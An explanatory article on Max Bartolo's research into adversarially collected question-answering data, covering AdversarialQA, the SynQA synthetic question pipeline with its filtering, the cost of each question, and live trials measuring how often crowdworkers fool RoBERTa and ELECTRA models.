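# Max Bartolo's work on synthetic adversarial questions and generative annotation assistants

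## Why collect questions that fool a model, and why is it expensive?

In adversarial data collection, people create training and test data for language models by writing examples meant to make a working model fail, and the model answers each one on the spot. Researchers call this dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), and they call the model being tested the model in the loop. In standard data collection, people write the same kind of example with no model to fool. Max Bartolo, a researcher at University College London and later also at Facebook AI Research, has worked on the method since 2020, when *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used it to collect 36,000 questions, now known as AdversarialQA. Models trained on these questions do better on hard ones, but each question costs much more than an ordinary one, and Bartolo tried to reduce that cost in two later projects.

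The task throughout is extractive question answering, in which a model is given a passage and a question and must select the span of the passage that answers it. The best-known dataset for this is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from Wikipedia, write up to five questions on each, and highlight the answers. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs.

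Two scores are standard. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predicted answers that are identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "New York" and the model selects "New York City". EM is 0. Two of the model's three words are in the reference, a precision of 2/3, and both reference words are in the model's answer, a recall of 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum:

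F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, or 80%.

Several models recur in this work. BiDAF, from 2017, predates the practice of training a network on huge amounts of general text before teaching it a task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns from such text by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa is Facebook's version of BERT, trained longer on more text. ELECTRA learns by detecting which words in a sentence a smaller network has replaced. BART learns to restore damaged text, and because it outputs text, it can write questions.

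### Shortcuts

Models scored very well on SQuAD by 2020, but a model can get many of its questions right without much reading. In tests that Bartolo and colleagues ran, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 93.6 on the validation questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues had measured 90.5 for people on the first release. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) examined three shortcuts: taking the answer from the first sentence of the passage, taking it from the sentence that shares the most words with the question, and choosing the only phrase of the right type. For example, if a question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, the model can answer with that date.

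In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated why models learn these shortcuts. They used SQuAD to build pairs of nearly identical items, one with a shortcut and one without. For example, "When did Luther graduate?" takes some understanding if the passage gives both 1501, when Luther entered the University of Erfurt, and 1506, when he received his master's degree. Without the sentence about 1501, the question is trivial. They trained models on different mixtures of the two versions. BiDAF scored an F1 of 69% on hard questions after training on hard questions alone, but 55% when nine in ten of its training questions had a shortcut. BERT showed the same pattern. BERT also learned the shortcut questions faster, reaching 90% F1 on them after 250 training steps, compared with 350 for the hard ones. A model learns the shortcut early,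 and if the shortcut works on most of the training data, few questions remain that require the model to learn more.

Ordinary crowdworkers write many easy questions, even when told not to. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues told workers to use their own words and disabled copy and paste. Bartolo and colleagues checked 100 SQuAD questions by hand and found that the passage still stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of them.

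DADC addresses this problem while workers are writing the questions. If a model trained on SQuAD can find the answer by matching words or types, the worker has to think of another question. Among the questions people wrote against BiDAF, the share with a nearly verbatim answer fell to 8%. These questions also shared shorter runs of words with their passages, and fewer asked for dates, names or numbers. Much of the later work uses Dynabench, an open-source web platform where people write examples against live models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Dynabench*, and the industry association MLCommons has since formed a working group to develop it.

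### The "Beat the AI" protocol

Bartolo and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Candidates practised writing questions and highlighting answers, then did a full task against BiDAF, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Of 1,386 people who took this test, 752 passed.

A qualified worker read a passage from SQuAD, wrote a question, and highlighted the answer. The model in the loop answered the same question from the passage, and the software computed the F1 between the two answers. If the F1 was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again. Otherwise, the question went into the dataset. The threshold allows for slightly longer spans, so the model's answer in the New York example easily counts as correct. The rule is still crude. If a model had answered the precipitation question with "water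 vapor that falls under gravity", the F1 would be 29%, and the worker would have "fooled" the model even though its answer contained the right word.

The researchers collected questions this way three times, once each with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa in the loop, all trained on SQuAD. Each run produced 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions. AdversarialQA has three parts, D_BiDAF, D_BERT and D_RoBERTa, each named after the model it fooled.

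A question can fool a model because it is hard or because it is bad, so the protocol needed checks. The researchers inspected a sample of every worker's output, about 11 tasks for someone who had done 100. They disqualified the 99 workers whose success rate fell below 80% and discarded all their data. For the validation and test questions, at least three other people tried to answer, and a question stayed only if one of them matched the original answer. Between 83% and 88% of questions passed, with the lowest rate for those written against RoBERTa. The 30,000 training questions did not go through this last check. If they resemble the others, something like one in seven has an answer that three readers would not reproduce, though some of those will be fair but difficult questions.

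### What one question costs

Each task paid $2.00 and asked for up to five questions that fooled the model. The table shows the mean task times and success rates Bartolo and colleagues reported, and the per-question figures derived from them, assuming a worker delivers all five.

| Model in the loop | Mean time per task | Time per question | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
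| BiDAF | 551.8 s | 110 s | 59.4% | 1.7 |
| BERT | 722.4 s | 144 s | 47.1% | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa | 686.4 s | 137 s | 44.0% | 2.3 |

The writing alone costs 40 cents a question if a worker submits all five questions in a task, and 67 cents if they submit only three. The whole project, including qualification and validation, cost about $27,000, or 75 cents for each of the 36,000 questions.

For comparison, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $9 an hour and asked for five questions in about four minutes, which works out to 48 seconds and 12 cents per question before any checking. Adversarial writing therefore took two to three times as long and cost more than three times as much, though the true gap may be smaller because four minutes was the requested pace. The adversarial fee was also flat, so it didn't reflect the extra time needed to fool a stronger model. Workers instead earned less per hour, about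 $10 when writing against BERT compared with about $13 against BiDAF.

Adversarial examples have cost more to collect in other research too. Kiela and colleagues asked the creators of three datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, how much each validated example had cost. The two ordinary datasets cost about $0.50 and $0.64 per example, and the adversarial one, ANLI, cost about $1.00. Kiela and colleagues expect the price to rise as models improve, because better models are harder to fool. In the later rounds of ANLI, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error. They defend the expense by betting that a hard dataset will stay useful for longer.

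### Is the data worth the price?

Whether adversarial questions make better training data than ordinary ones depends a great deal on what the trained model will have to answer. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each dataset, so quantity could not explain the differences. On the test questions of D_RoBERTa, which were written to fool RoBERTa, training on SQuAD gave an F1 of 22.1 and training on D_RoBERTa gave 41.0. Training on D_BiDAF, whose questions were written against the much weaker BiDAF and were the quickest to collect, did almost as well, at 39.9. On ordinary SQuAD questions the order reversed, with an F1 of 82.8 after training on SQuAD, 80.0 after D_BiDAF and 72.1 after D_RoBERTa.

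Training on all of SQuAD and all of AdversarialQA removed that penalty. RoBERTa then scored 86.9 on SQuAD, slightly above its score when trained on SQuAD alone, and its F1 on D_RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 52.7, compared with 73.7 for people. Some of the difficulty, though, is specific to the trained model that annotators were trying to fool. That model had an EM of zero on these test questions by construction, but copies retrained on the same data with different random seeds averaged 16.1.

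Some of the difference in this comparison may come from the people, because the SQuAD questions were written years earlier by other workers under other instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that possibility by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All three groups used the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

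The researchers then built three training sets with the same number of questions on each passage. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, for example, they put those three in the first set, any three from the same adversarial group in the second, and three from the standard group in the third. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set.

On AdversarialQA, models trained on adversarial questions usually did better than models trained on standard ones. RoBERTa reached an exact match (EM) score of 21.9 on D_RoBERTa when trained on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8 when trained on standard questions. However, training on questions written against ELECTRA did not improve ELECTRA itself.

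The results were different on MRQA, a test of how well a model handles unfamiliar material. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) had converted eighteen datasets to the extractive format, from sources such as biomedical abstracts, film plots and school exams. Kaushik and colleagues used twelve of them. On nine of the twelve, BERT did significantly better after standard training than after training on the questions that had fooled it, and on six of those nine the margin was more than ten points of EM. On the biomedical set, the scores were 35.1 and 23.5 respectively. The other two models mostly showed the same pattern. The clearest exception was DROP, whose creators had themselves used a model in the loop. Adding the original training data narrowed the gap on several sets but did not close it on all of them.

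This is probably because workers who earn a bonus when the model errs write the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. Workers trying to fool BERT wrote fewer "when" and "who" questions than the standard group and more that needed arithmetic. One asked for the number one less than the largest number in the passage. Training on these questions exposes a model to fewer of the kinds people ordinarily ask.

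Roughly 13,600 of the 50,000 or so questions written against BERT ended up in the set that had fooled it. At 15 cents per question written plus the 15-cent bonus, each success cost about 70 cents in wages, compared with 15 cents for a standard question. Yet models trained on random samples from the adversarial group typically did better on both AdversarialQA and MRQA than models trained only on the successes. A project that keeps only the successful questions may therefore be discarding useful data it has already paid for.

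Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, but the case for DADC rests partly on repeatedly retraining the model on its failures and having people find new ones in the retrained model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, did this for twenty rounds. To make that affordable, they switched to natural language inference and used only ten passages. Workers wrote 550 statements per round under each of three conditions: no model, a fixed model, and a model retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 statements that researchers wrote without a model in the loop.

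Standard data gave better results for the first four rounds, but then its gains leveled off. By round twenty, the retrained-model condition reached 84.4% accuracy with 26% fewer errors than the standard condition, which implies that the standard condition reached about 79%. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The adversarial statements were also more varied and complex, and word overlap gave away the answer less often.

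This is good evidence that training on adversarial data can give better results even on test questions that are not adversarial. It does not overturn the MRQA result, because the test statements concerned the same ten passages as the training data, and all three conditions scored about the same on two outside datasets. An adversarial example also cost about twice as much as a standard one, so the money for twenty rounds of DADC would have paid for forty standard rounds. Wallace and colleagues still consider DADC better value, since standard data had stopped helping much, but nobody collected the extra twenty standard rounds to check.

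So the data is most useful in large amounts and alongside ordinary questions, but large amounts are expensive to collect. One solution is to have a program write many more questions from the ones people have already written, as *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) proposed with the method known as SynQA. The other is to help the writers, as Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) did in *Models in the Loop* by giving crowdworkers a generative annotation assistant, which suggests questions that they can accept, edit or reject.

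## How does SynQA generate adversarial questions?

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* divides SynQA into four stages: selecting passages, using one model to choose answers in each passage, using another to write a question for each answer, and filtering or relabelling the results.

One of the paper's examples is a passage about the Master, a villain in the British television series *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, Derek Jacobi reintroduced the character in the 2007 episode "Utopia", and John Simm took over the role during that story. By the 2014 episode "Dark Water", the Master had become a woman called Missy, played by Michelle Gomez.

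### Choosing passages and answers

Passage selection is the simplest stage. The *Doctor Who* passage comes from SQuAD, as do all the passages in the basic version of SynQA. People had already written both standard and adversarial questions about some of these passages, so the researchers could pool the answers they had chosen as examples of good answers. The researchers trained the answer selector and the question generator on only about 2,600 of SQuAD's nearly 19,000 training passages, so most of the passages were new to both models when the full system ran. This made it harder for the generator to repeat questions it had memorised.

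The next step is to decide which spans of a passage to ask about. "Derek Jacobi", "2007" and "Missy" are obvious choices here, and standard language-processing software can find names, dates and noun phrases like these. But people also choose longer and less predictable spans, which often overlap. "2007", "Utopia" and "the 2007 episode 'Utopia'" could each answer a different question. A common method of finding answers labels each word as inside or outside an answer, so it can't represent overlaps. Once it has labelled all four words of the longest span as inside, it can't also mark "2007" as a separate answer. This was a real limitation because most passages in the pooled data contained overlapping answers.

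The researchers' solution, Self-Attention Labelling (SAL), gives every possible span its own score. RoBERTa reads the passage and converts each token, meaning a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. SAL derives two further lists from this, one representing the token as the start of an answer and the other representing it as the end. The probability that the span from token i to token j is a good answer is

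p(i, j) = σ(s_i · e_j / √d)

where s_i is the start representation of token i, e_j is the end representation of token j, and d is the length of each list. The dot product s_i · e_j multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by √d stops the total from growing just because the lists are long. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), then turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

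Suppose d is 64 and the dot product for "Derek" as a start and "Jacobi" as an end is 16. Dividing by 8, the square root of d, gives 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88. SAL keeps spans that score above 0.5, so "Derek Jacobi" becomes a candidate answer. If the dot product for "Derek Jacobi provided" is −16, that span scores 0.12 and SAL rejects it.

SAL adapts this calculation from attention, the mechanism that models like RoBERTa use to relate the words in a text to each other. Attention normally makes the scores add up to 1, so raising one score lowers others. The sigmoid instead treats each span as a separate yes-or-no decision, so "2007" and "the 2007 episode 'Utopia'" can both score 0.9.

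A passage of 100 tokens has 5,050 possible spans, and people will have chosen only a few, so a model could be right almost every time by rejecting every span. To prevent this, the researchers gave the spans people had chosen extra weight during training. They also ruled out spans above a maximum length.

SAL reached an F1 of 33.7 at finding the answers people had chosen, compared with 28.6 for the best alternative, a BART model that writes out likely answers. This F1 is stricter than the one used to score question answering, because a candidate counts only if it matches the whole of a human-chosen answer, apart from details such as capital letters. The scores are low partly because the measure also penalises every sensible span that nobody happened to ask about. It matters more whether the answers a method selects lead to useful training data. SAL had a clear benefit there too, even when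 the researchers gave each method the same number of synthetic questions.

### Writing the questions

The question generator is BART-Large. The researchers gave it a passage and an answer and trained it to produce the question a person had written for that answer. Its training data combined the adversarial questions in AdversarialQA with 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages.

BART writes a question one token at a time. SynQA uses beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial questions at each step and outputs the most probable complete one. The researchers also tried sampling words more randomly, which produced more varied questions but took about twice as much computation and made little difference to the models trained on them. They also tried having BART choose the answer and write the question in a single step, but it tended to choose similar answers, and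 the resulting data was less useful than data from the separate stages.

To see how much the training questions matter, the researchers trained versions of the generator on different sources and gave each the answer "Derek Jacobi". The version trained only on SQuAD produced a question about who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode "Utopia", which a model can answer from a single sentence, mostly by matching words. A version trained only on adversarial questions produced one about who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm, which requires working out the order of events across two sentences. Another version trained on adversarial questions produced a fluent question about who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor, but Simm played the Master, not the Doctor, and "Derek Jacobi" can't be the answer.

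The researchers checked 30 questions from each version of the generator by hand. A question was valid if a single span answered it, one answer was clearly the best, a person could find that answer given enough time, and the generator had started from that answer. The version trained on a mixture of SQuAD and AdversarialQA produced 28 valid questions (93.3%), compared with 23 (76.7%) for the version trained on AdversarialQA alone. With samples this small, two equally reliable generators would differ by at least that much about one time in seven, so the check is weak evidence that the mixture produces fewer faulty questions.

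When the generator attempted a complex question, the wording was usually fluent, but the question often no longer led to the intended answer. The generator did fairly well on questions that relied on outside knowledge and less well on those that required piecing together information from the passage, such as "What is the first place mentioned?" Simple questions are probably easier because the generator can make one by rearranging the sentence that contains the answer, which keeps the question tied to that answer. For a harder question, it has to combine several facts correctly, and it doesn't check while generating that the finished question still leads to the original answer.

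Fewer faults did not always mean better training data, however. The researchers used each version to generate about 87,000 questions from answers people had chosen, then trained a question answering model on each set. The paper describes the mixture as consistently the best source, but on D_RoBERTa, the hardest part of AdversarialQA, it led to an F1 of 28.8, while a generator trained only on adversarial questions led to 33.3. Training on the human-written questions in SQuAD gives 26.7. So generated questions can keep some of what makes adversarial questions useful, even if a fair number of them are wrong.

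### Filtering without losing the hard questions

Round-trip consistency is a common way to remove faulty questions. The generator writes a question for a given answer, and a separate question answering model then tries to answer it. The filter keeps the question only if the model gives the original answer. Bartolo and colleagues later noted that many question generation systems filter in this way.

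If the checking model gets an adversarial question wrong, the question may be faulty, or it may be the kind of hard question that SynQA is supposed to produce. A strict filter therefore removes useful hard questions along with faulty ones, while a loose filter leaves wrong answers in the next model's training data.

The researchers addressed this by using six question answering models instead of one. Models trained on the same data from different random starting points often disagree about hard questions, so the pattern of their answers is more informative than one model's success or failure. Counting how many models found the intended answer also worked much better than using their confidence.

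Even with six models, round-trip consistency only allows a question to be kept or discarded. Self-training adds the option of changing its answer to one that the models predict. The version that worked best followed these rules:

1. If at least five of the six models give the intended answer, keep the question and answer.
2. Otherwise, if at least two models agree with each other, replace the intended answer with the one they agree on.
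3. Otherwise, discard the question.

The table applies the rules to three questions about the *Doctor Who* passage. The generator started from "Derek Jacobi" each time. The second question and the predictions are invented for illustration.

| Question | Six predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm? | Derek Jacobi (5), John Simm (1) | Keep "Derek Jacobi" |
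| Who returned to the role several times? | John Simm (4), Derek Jacobi (1), Michelle Gomez (1) | Change the answer to "John Simm" |
| Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor? | Six different answers | Discard |

The second question shows why relabelling is useful. The question is good but its answer is wrong, so round-trip consistency filtering would have discarded it.

But the six models can also agree on a wrong answer. If three of them had answered "Michelle Gomez" to the question about the Tenth Doctor, and the other three had each given a different answer, SynQA would have kept the question with "Michelle Gomez" as its answer, even though the question has no correct answer. If the new answer is always the most common prediction, the rules amount to a vote among the six models, and the generator's original answer has very little influence. This could be a problem for the hardest questions,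 since models that have learned the same shortcuts tend to make the same mistakes.

In practice, relabelling helped more than it hurt. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the output of each filter, using only synthetic questions, and tested it on D_RoBERTa. Round-trip consistency led to an F1 of 40.3 and self-training to 44.6. Also removing questions whose answers had lower SAL confidence scores raised F1 to 45.9. Self-training discards fewer questions than round-trip consistency, so the extra data could explain some of its advantage, but self-training still helped considerably when the researchers made the datasets the same size.

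They also tried filtering by the probability that BART assigned to each question it generated, and by an estimate of whether training on the question would increase the model's errors on validation questions. Neither method did better than self-training.

### How far synthetic questions go on their own

With the best filter, a model trained only on synthetic questions did nearly as well on SQuAD as one trained on the human-written questions in SQuAD and AdversarialQA. It did worse on adversarial questions, and the gap was larger when annotators had been trying to fool a stronger model.

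| Test questions | F1 points behind human data |
|---|---|
| D_BiDAF | 2.2 |
| D_BERT | 6.6 |
| D_RoBERTa | 8.3 |

On D_RoBERTa, the scores are 45.9 for synthetic data and 54.2 for human data. The synthetic score is much better than the 28.8 that the same mixture of training questions produced before the researchers added filtering and generated more questions. The widening gap also fits the pipeline's weaknesses. The generator is least reliable on complex questions, and the six models are most likely to disagree, or to agree on a wrong answer, when a question is hard.

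"Synthetic data alone" is also a slightly generous description, because people wrote every question that BART learned from, chose every answer that SAL learned from, and wrote the data that the six models checking the results learned question answering from. The experiment shows that SynQA can greatly extend an existing collection of adversarial questions, but it doesn't show that collecting them is unnecessary.

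### Training on synthetic and human questions

Synthetic and human-written questions have different strengths, so the final method uses both. The researchers trained RoBERTa first on 314,811 synthetic questions about SQuAD passages, then on the human-written questions in SQuAD and AdversarialQA. This worked slightly better than training on all the data together. One plausible explanation is that the model gets a lot of practice from the synthetic questions, some of which have wrong answers, and training on the cleaner human data afterward can correct the errors it learned.

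The model trains on the synthetic questions about once and the human-written ones twice, according to the *roberta-large-synqa* page on Hugging Face. There are about 118,000 human-written training questions, so even the basic version trains on more synthetic examples than human-written ones, counting repeats.

The synthetic set is more than ten times the size of AdversarialQA's 30,000 training questions. Each AdversarialQA question cost 75 cents, so collecting as many questions from people as the synthetic set has would have cost about $236,000. SynQA saved less than that, because a synthetic question is probably worth less than a human one and takes computing time to generate, but the price of human questions explains why the researchers accepted some bad synthetic ones.

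An extended version adds 1.5 million synthetic questions about Wikipedia passages from outside SQuAD, bringing the total to about 1.8 million. To keep test material out of the training data, the researchers removed any new passage that shared eight consecutive words with the evaluation data. Training is otherwise the same, with about one pass through the synthetic data and two through the human data, according to Hugging Face's *roberta-large-synqa-ext*.

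More passages give the generator new subjects to ask about, but they don't necessarily teach it new ways of asking. Bartolo and colleagues later wrote that the method limits the variety of the extra questions because a model writes them all without further human input. They also saw no guarantee that synthetic questions that help one model would help a stronger or weaker one, or stay useful over further rounds of data collection.

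## Did training on synthetic questions make models harder to fool?

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* compares four versions of RoBERTa. The SQuAD model was trained on SQuAD alone, and the AdversarialQA model was trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The SynQA and extended SynQA models were trained on both of these human-written datasets plus about 315,000 and 1.8 million synthetic questions, respectively. The AdversarialQA model is the important baseline because it differs from the two SynQA models only in having no synthetic questions in its training data.

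### Results on fixed tests

Synthetic questions raised F1 by 2.3 points on D_BiDAF, 4.1 on D_BERT and 4.9 on D_RoBERTa. These figures slightly overstate the gains because each comes from the better of the two synthetic models on that part. Still, the gains were largest on the hardest questions, where the AdversarialQA model had the most room to improve.

AdversarialQA is also a favourable test for SynQA. The question generator learned from AdversarialQA's training questions, and people wrote the test questions under the same rules against the same three models. A model could score higher by getting used to that style of question without becoming much better at reading.

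MRQA is a useful check on this because its questions come from other sources, and synthetic data improved results on nine of its twelve datasets. But with the extended synthetic data, F1 on TriviaQA fell from 70.8 to 65.5. Trivia enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's questions without seeing the passages, whereas BART generates every question from a passage, so the very large amount of synthetic data may have fitted the model to the wrong kind of question.

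The researchers also used CheckList, a set of tests that fill in templates to produce many simple questions about one skill at a time. The average failure rate fell from 22.4% without synthetic questions to 20.7% for the basic SynQA model and 19.3% for the extended one. But the extended model got worse at simple questions that depend on knowing who "he" or "she" refers to. For example, a test might use the statement "Anna and Mark are friends. She is a doctor and he is a teacher" and the question "Who is the teacher?"

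### The live trial

The researchers also ran a live trial with crowdworkers to test whether people would find new ways to fool the model, which none of these tests can show. They randomly assigned each worker to one of the four models. Each model had 30 to 40 workers and received 705 to 820 questions. Workers earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for fooling the model.

The main measure was the validated model error rate (vMER), the percentage of valid human-written questions that the model answers wrongly. A low vMER means the model is robust, the annotators are not very good at fooling it, or both.

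The researchers then averaged the annotators' individual rates to get the macro-averaged rate, or mvMER. Suppose one annotator writes 10 valid questions and fools the model with 3, while another writes 90 and fools it with 9. Pooling the questions gives a vMER of 12 out of 100, or 12%. Their individual rates are 30% and 10%, so the mvMER is 20%. This keeps one productive annotator from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of weight to people who wrote only a few questions.

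| Model | mvMER | Pooled vMER |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| AdversarialQA | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| SynQA | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Extended SynQA | 12.3% | 9.2% |

By either measure, annotators fooled the SynQA model about half as often as the AdversarialQA model. This is the best evidence for the method, because the annotators could ask anything and faced a randomly chosen model.

The trial results also differed from those on the fixed tests. Adding AdversarialQA to the training data roughly doubled RoBERTa's F1 on D_RoBERTa but reduced mvMER by only about three points. Adding SynQA raised F1 by less than five points but halved mvMER. A model can therefore improve a lot on old adversarial questions but only a little against people writing new ones, or the other way around.

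Only about 50 questions fooled the SynQA model, a pooled vMER of 6.7% on 700 to 800 questions. Its advantage over the AdversarialQA model is still unlikely to be due to chance. The model with the most synthetic data was fooled more often than the SynQA model, but that difference is much less certain. If the questions were independent, two equally robust models would differ by 2.5 points or more about 6% to 8% of the time, and the true probability is higher because questions by the same person tend to resemble each other. So the trial doesn't establish that the extra 1.5 million questions did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

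### Does a stronger model still benefit?

RoBERTa was not the best model available for the task, so the researchers repeated the fixed tests with ELECTRA. On AdversarialQA, switching from RoBERTa to ELECTRA improved results about as much as training RoBERTa with SynQA's synthetic questions. The two improvements partly added up, as SynQA raised ELECTRA's F1 by up to 3 points. The Hugging Face page for *electra-large-synqa* describes the same two-stage training as for RoBERTa.

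With SynQA, ELECTRA reached an F1 of 77.6 on D_BiDAF, 71.5 on D_BERT and 63.2 on D_RoBERTa, which Bartolo and colleagues described as the best results on AdversarialQA at the time. The comparison between base models may be a little unfair to RoBERTa because annotators wrote a third of the questions to fool it. Phang and colleagues studied this problem in a paper that Bartolo, Kirk and colleagues (2022) published in *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*. They tried 18 models as the adversary and found that the choice of adversary could considerably change how the tested models ranked.

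AddSent avoids that particular problem, because it predates both RoBERTa and ELECTRA. It takes ordinary SQuAD questions and adds a sentence to the passage that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer. An appendix to the 2022 paper by Bartolo and colleagues gives these F1 scores:

| Training data | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.4 | 85.0 |
| SQuAD + AdversarialQA | 83.4 | 86.1 |
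| SQuAD + AdversarialQA + SynQA | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| SQuAD + AdversarialQA + extended SynQA | 87.1 | not reported |

SynQA clearly helped RoBERTa on this test but did not help ELECTRA. ELECTRA's drop from 86.1 to 85.7 is too small to count as harm, and its score on AddOneSent, a simpler version of the test, fell by a similar amount, from 89.9 to 89.2. ELECTRA had apparently already learned to ignore this kind of distraction, mostly before training on any adversarial questions.

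ELECTRA with SynQA was hard for crowdworkers to fool. When Bartolo and colleagues used it as the model in the loop for their later study, annotators writing without an assistant achieved a vMER of only 1.86%. They suggested that this was lower than the 8.8% for RoBERTa because ELECTRA was more robust and the questions were checked more strictly. But the halving of the error rate was measured on RoBERTa, and no group of annotators tried to fool ELECTRA without SynQA, so nobody knows how much of ELECTRA's low rate is due to synthetic data.

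### What did SynQA save?

SynQA needed no new annotation, and paying people to write more adversarial questions would probably have been a poor alternative. When the researchers increased the human-written adversarial data from 8,000 to 10,000 questions, F1 rose by only about 0.5. At AdversarialQA's price of 75 cents per question, those 2,000 questions would cost $1,500. If every further 2,000 questions also added 0.5 F1, matching SynQA's gain of 4.9 on D_RoBERTa would take about 20,000 questions and cost $15,000. This rough estimate is probably too low, since returns were already diminishing, but it is a better guide to the saving than $236,000, the price of replacing every synthetic question with a human-written one.

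However, the researchers did not compare the two methods on the same budget. Such a comparison should also let annotators write questions against an updated model, which might produce more useful questions than another batch written against the old one. SynQA could still perform better, but the published results don't show whether it would.

Making a model harder to fool also makes the next round of human data more expensive. Based on the trial's pooled vMER, and leaving aside invalid questions, an annotator needed about 6.5 questions for each one that fooled the AdversarialQA model. At the trial's pay rate of 20 cents per question plus the bonus, each success cost $1.79. Against the SynQA model, an annotator needed about 15 questions, and each success cost $3.49.

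Fooling ELECTRA trained with SynQA takes even longer. Annotators took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, and dividing that by the vMER of 1.86% gives about 55 minutes for each success. Bartolo and colleagues give a higher figure of 81 minutes. This difficulty is desirable in a robust model, but it slows the collection of more questions that the model gets wrong.

### How much human data does the mixture need?

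Later work supports the decision to combine synthetic questions with human ones. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate training data for eight datasets, four for question answering and four for checking claims against a text. They kept the total amount of data fixed and gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human data lowered performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. With 5,000 training examples, models did reliably better when 125 came from people than when none did.

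They also estimated how many synthetic examples would help as much as 200 additional human ones. For ROPES, a question answering dataset, the median estimate was about 6,000, or 30 synthetic examples for each human one. If a human question costs 75 cents, synthetic questions would be cheaper for the same benefit only if they cost less than 2.5 cents each. That threshold is very rough, because the middle half of the estimates for ROPES alone ran from about 3,600 to 22,000. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset on which more data had largely stopped helping, the median was only 237.

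These experiments used ordinary data and a different generator, so the exact ratios don't carry over to SynQA, but the general pattern fits. SynQA's synthetic questions did worse than human data when used alone, but helped when added to it. Ashok and May also found that synthetic questions and answers contained more wording copied from the passage than human ones, though they were about as varied. A generator that copies more from the passage may bring back the shortcuts that adversarial collection is meant to remove.

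### Who is trying to fool the model?

A vMER depends on the annotators as well as the model, as a 2022 competition showed. Each team in the first track had to write 100 questions to fool a question answering model on Dynabench. According to DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), teams could practise against the model without limit beforehand, an expert would check their questions, and the highest vMER would win. A team called longhorns, which took a systematic approach based on linguistics, reported placing first with an error rate of 62%, pending validation.

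This result should almost certainly be compared with the 1.86% that crowdworkers managed against ELECTRA, rather than the 8.8% from the earlier trial, which probably used a different model. That makes the gap much larger. The organisers' rules referred only to the "current best QA model". *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022), written by another competing team, attributes that model to the SynQA paper, which covers both RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The project's code page, *improving qa model robustness*, identifies ELECTRA with SynQA as the model in the loop for the third round of question answering on Dynabench. That model was also at the top of the Dynabench leaderboard when Bartolo and colleagues ran their later study.

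Much of that gap probably comes from effort. Romero Diaz and colleagues all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, and by their own count the model failed on 55 of their 100 questions. When one of them worked alone, 49 questions took almost nine hours, or 11 minutes each, compared with about one minute for the crowdworkers. They also skipped passages that looked unpromising. They needed about 26 minutes for each model failure that the platform recognised. That made them two or three times as fast as the crowdworkers at finding failures, a much smaller gap than the one in error rates.

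The platform initially missed 10 of those 55 failures, mainly because of the 40% F1 threshold. For example, one passage mentioned a producer developing a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. When asked what he was working on, the model gave the title of the original film, which shared enough words with the correct answer to pass. Romero (2022) raised this with the organisers in *Task 1 false positives*, and Bartolo agreed that such questions had fooled the model and asked teams to flag them by hand. If the earlier trial missed failures in the same way, all four of its error rates are somewhat too low, though the models may still rank in the same order.

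Some of the questions that fooled the model give little evidence of how it would do in ordinary use. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that the model preferred short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", while their answer was a mysterious island in that ocean. They also wrote convoluted questions, including one that began "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They warned that as models improve, adversarial datasets of this kind may increasingly consist of long questions that nobody would naturally ask.

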